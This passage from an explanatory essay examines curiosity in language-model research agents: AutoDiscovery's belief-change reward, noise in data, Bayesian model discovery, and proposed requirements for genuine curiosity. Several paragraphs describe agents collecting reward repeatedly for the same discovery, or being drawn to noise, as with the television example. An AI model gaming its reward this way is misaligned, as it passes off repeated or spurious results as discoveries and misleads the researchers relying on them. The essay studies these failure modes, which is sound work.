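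With 500 experiments on each of 21 datasets, this search found 5–29% more belief-changing results than other search methods did. People with degrees in science or engineering found 67% of its discoveries surprising. When the reward was instead the model's own rating of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, they found between 11% and 21% of the discoveries surprising. But they rated the discoveries about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had guided the search.

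AutoDiscovery also has a form of the second failure. It asks for the model's prior belief about each hypothesis without mentioning earlier results, so after one experiment overturns a belief, close variants of the same hypothesis can earn the reward again. Its developers measured this in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) by showing the model the most relevant earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. The number of belief-changing results fell by 37%, from about 85 to 53 per run of 200 experiments. Human experts agreed that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 such results in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

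An ideal Bayesian agent can't collect the same information twice, but AutoDiscovery could because its prior never changed. Correcting the reward alone made almost no difference to how many real changes of belief it found. It found about 31% more when the researchers also made it skip hypotheses that earlier findings were already relevant to and prefer those least like anything it had tested. They measured this improvement using the model's own measure of belief, and did not show that the extra discoveries were more valuable.

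Noise in the data could also mislead such a system. If it tested 500 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing by accident, about 25 would pass, and the system would be rewarded for those the model had rightly doubted. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested AutoDiscovery on data with planted hypotheses. AutoDiscovery recovered 38% of them, and only 21% of its proposals were correct. The paper suggests that the reward may favour an unexpected correlation over a real but unsurprising cause. That would be an attraction to noise, but the scores don't establish it, because a language model that didn't use the reward and couldn't run code did about as badly.

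*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's beliefs outside the language model. The language model generates candidate explanations, and a separate Bayesian calculation evaluates them and chooses experiments to distinguish between them. On four benchmarks, this method predicted outcomes better than agents that relied on the language model for everything. It also prevents the agent from being credited repeatedly for the same discovery when it repeats an experiment.

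### Whether varied output is curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that most language-model agents aren't curious. The model's weights are fixed during use, so raising the randomness of its output, generating many candidates or retrieving more text changes what it produces, but not how well it predicts the world. An agent studying a new material might propose twenty varied hypotheses and test them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, then run the one it expects to learn the most from.

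They set out four requirements: the agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions that it expects will improve them, and keep what it has learned after the text leaves its working context. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also decide for itself what to predict. Methods that reward a model for improbable output fail the first requirement because they measure variety in the model's own text. Agents that store notes on past mistakes usually fail the third because they don't choose actions in order to learn from them.

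A model's predictions improve as its context fills with observations, which is the strongest objection to the argument of Amayuelas and colleagues. They accept this, but reply that the improvement doesn't guide the agent's next action and is lost once the context is gone. Their reply seems right for an agent with no other memory or objective. They count AutoDiscovery among the few systems that choose actions for the information each action is expected to provide.

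Meeting these requirements wouldn't protect an agent from either failure. The third allows the agent to measure expected improvement by its prediction error, the measure that led game-playing agents to the television. WorldLLM, one of the paper's model examples, worked best with prediction error, while a version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The fifth requirement leaves the agent free to choose an inexhaustible source. The paper's proposed test for curiosity is whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are equally useful for its task. Adding a third action that returns random results would also show whether the agent can tell information from noise.
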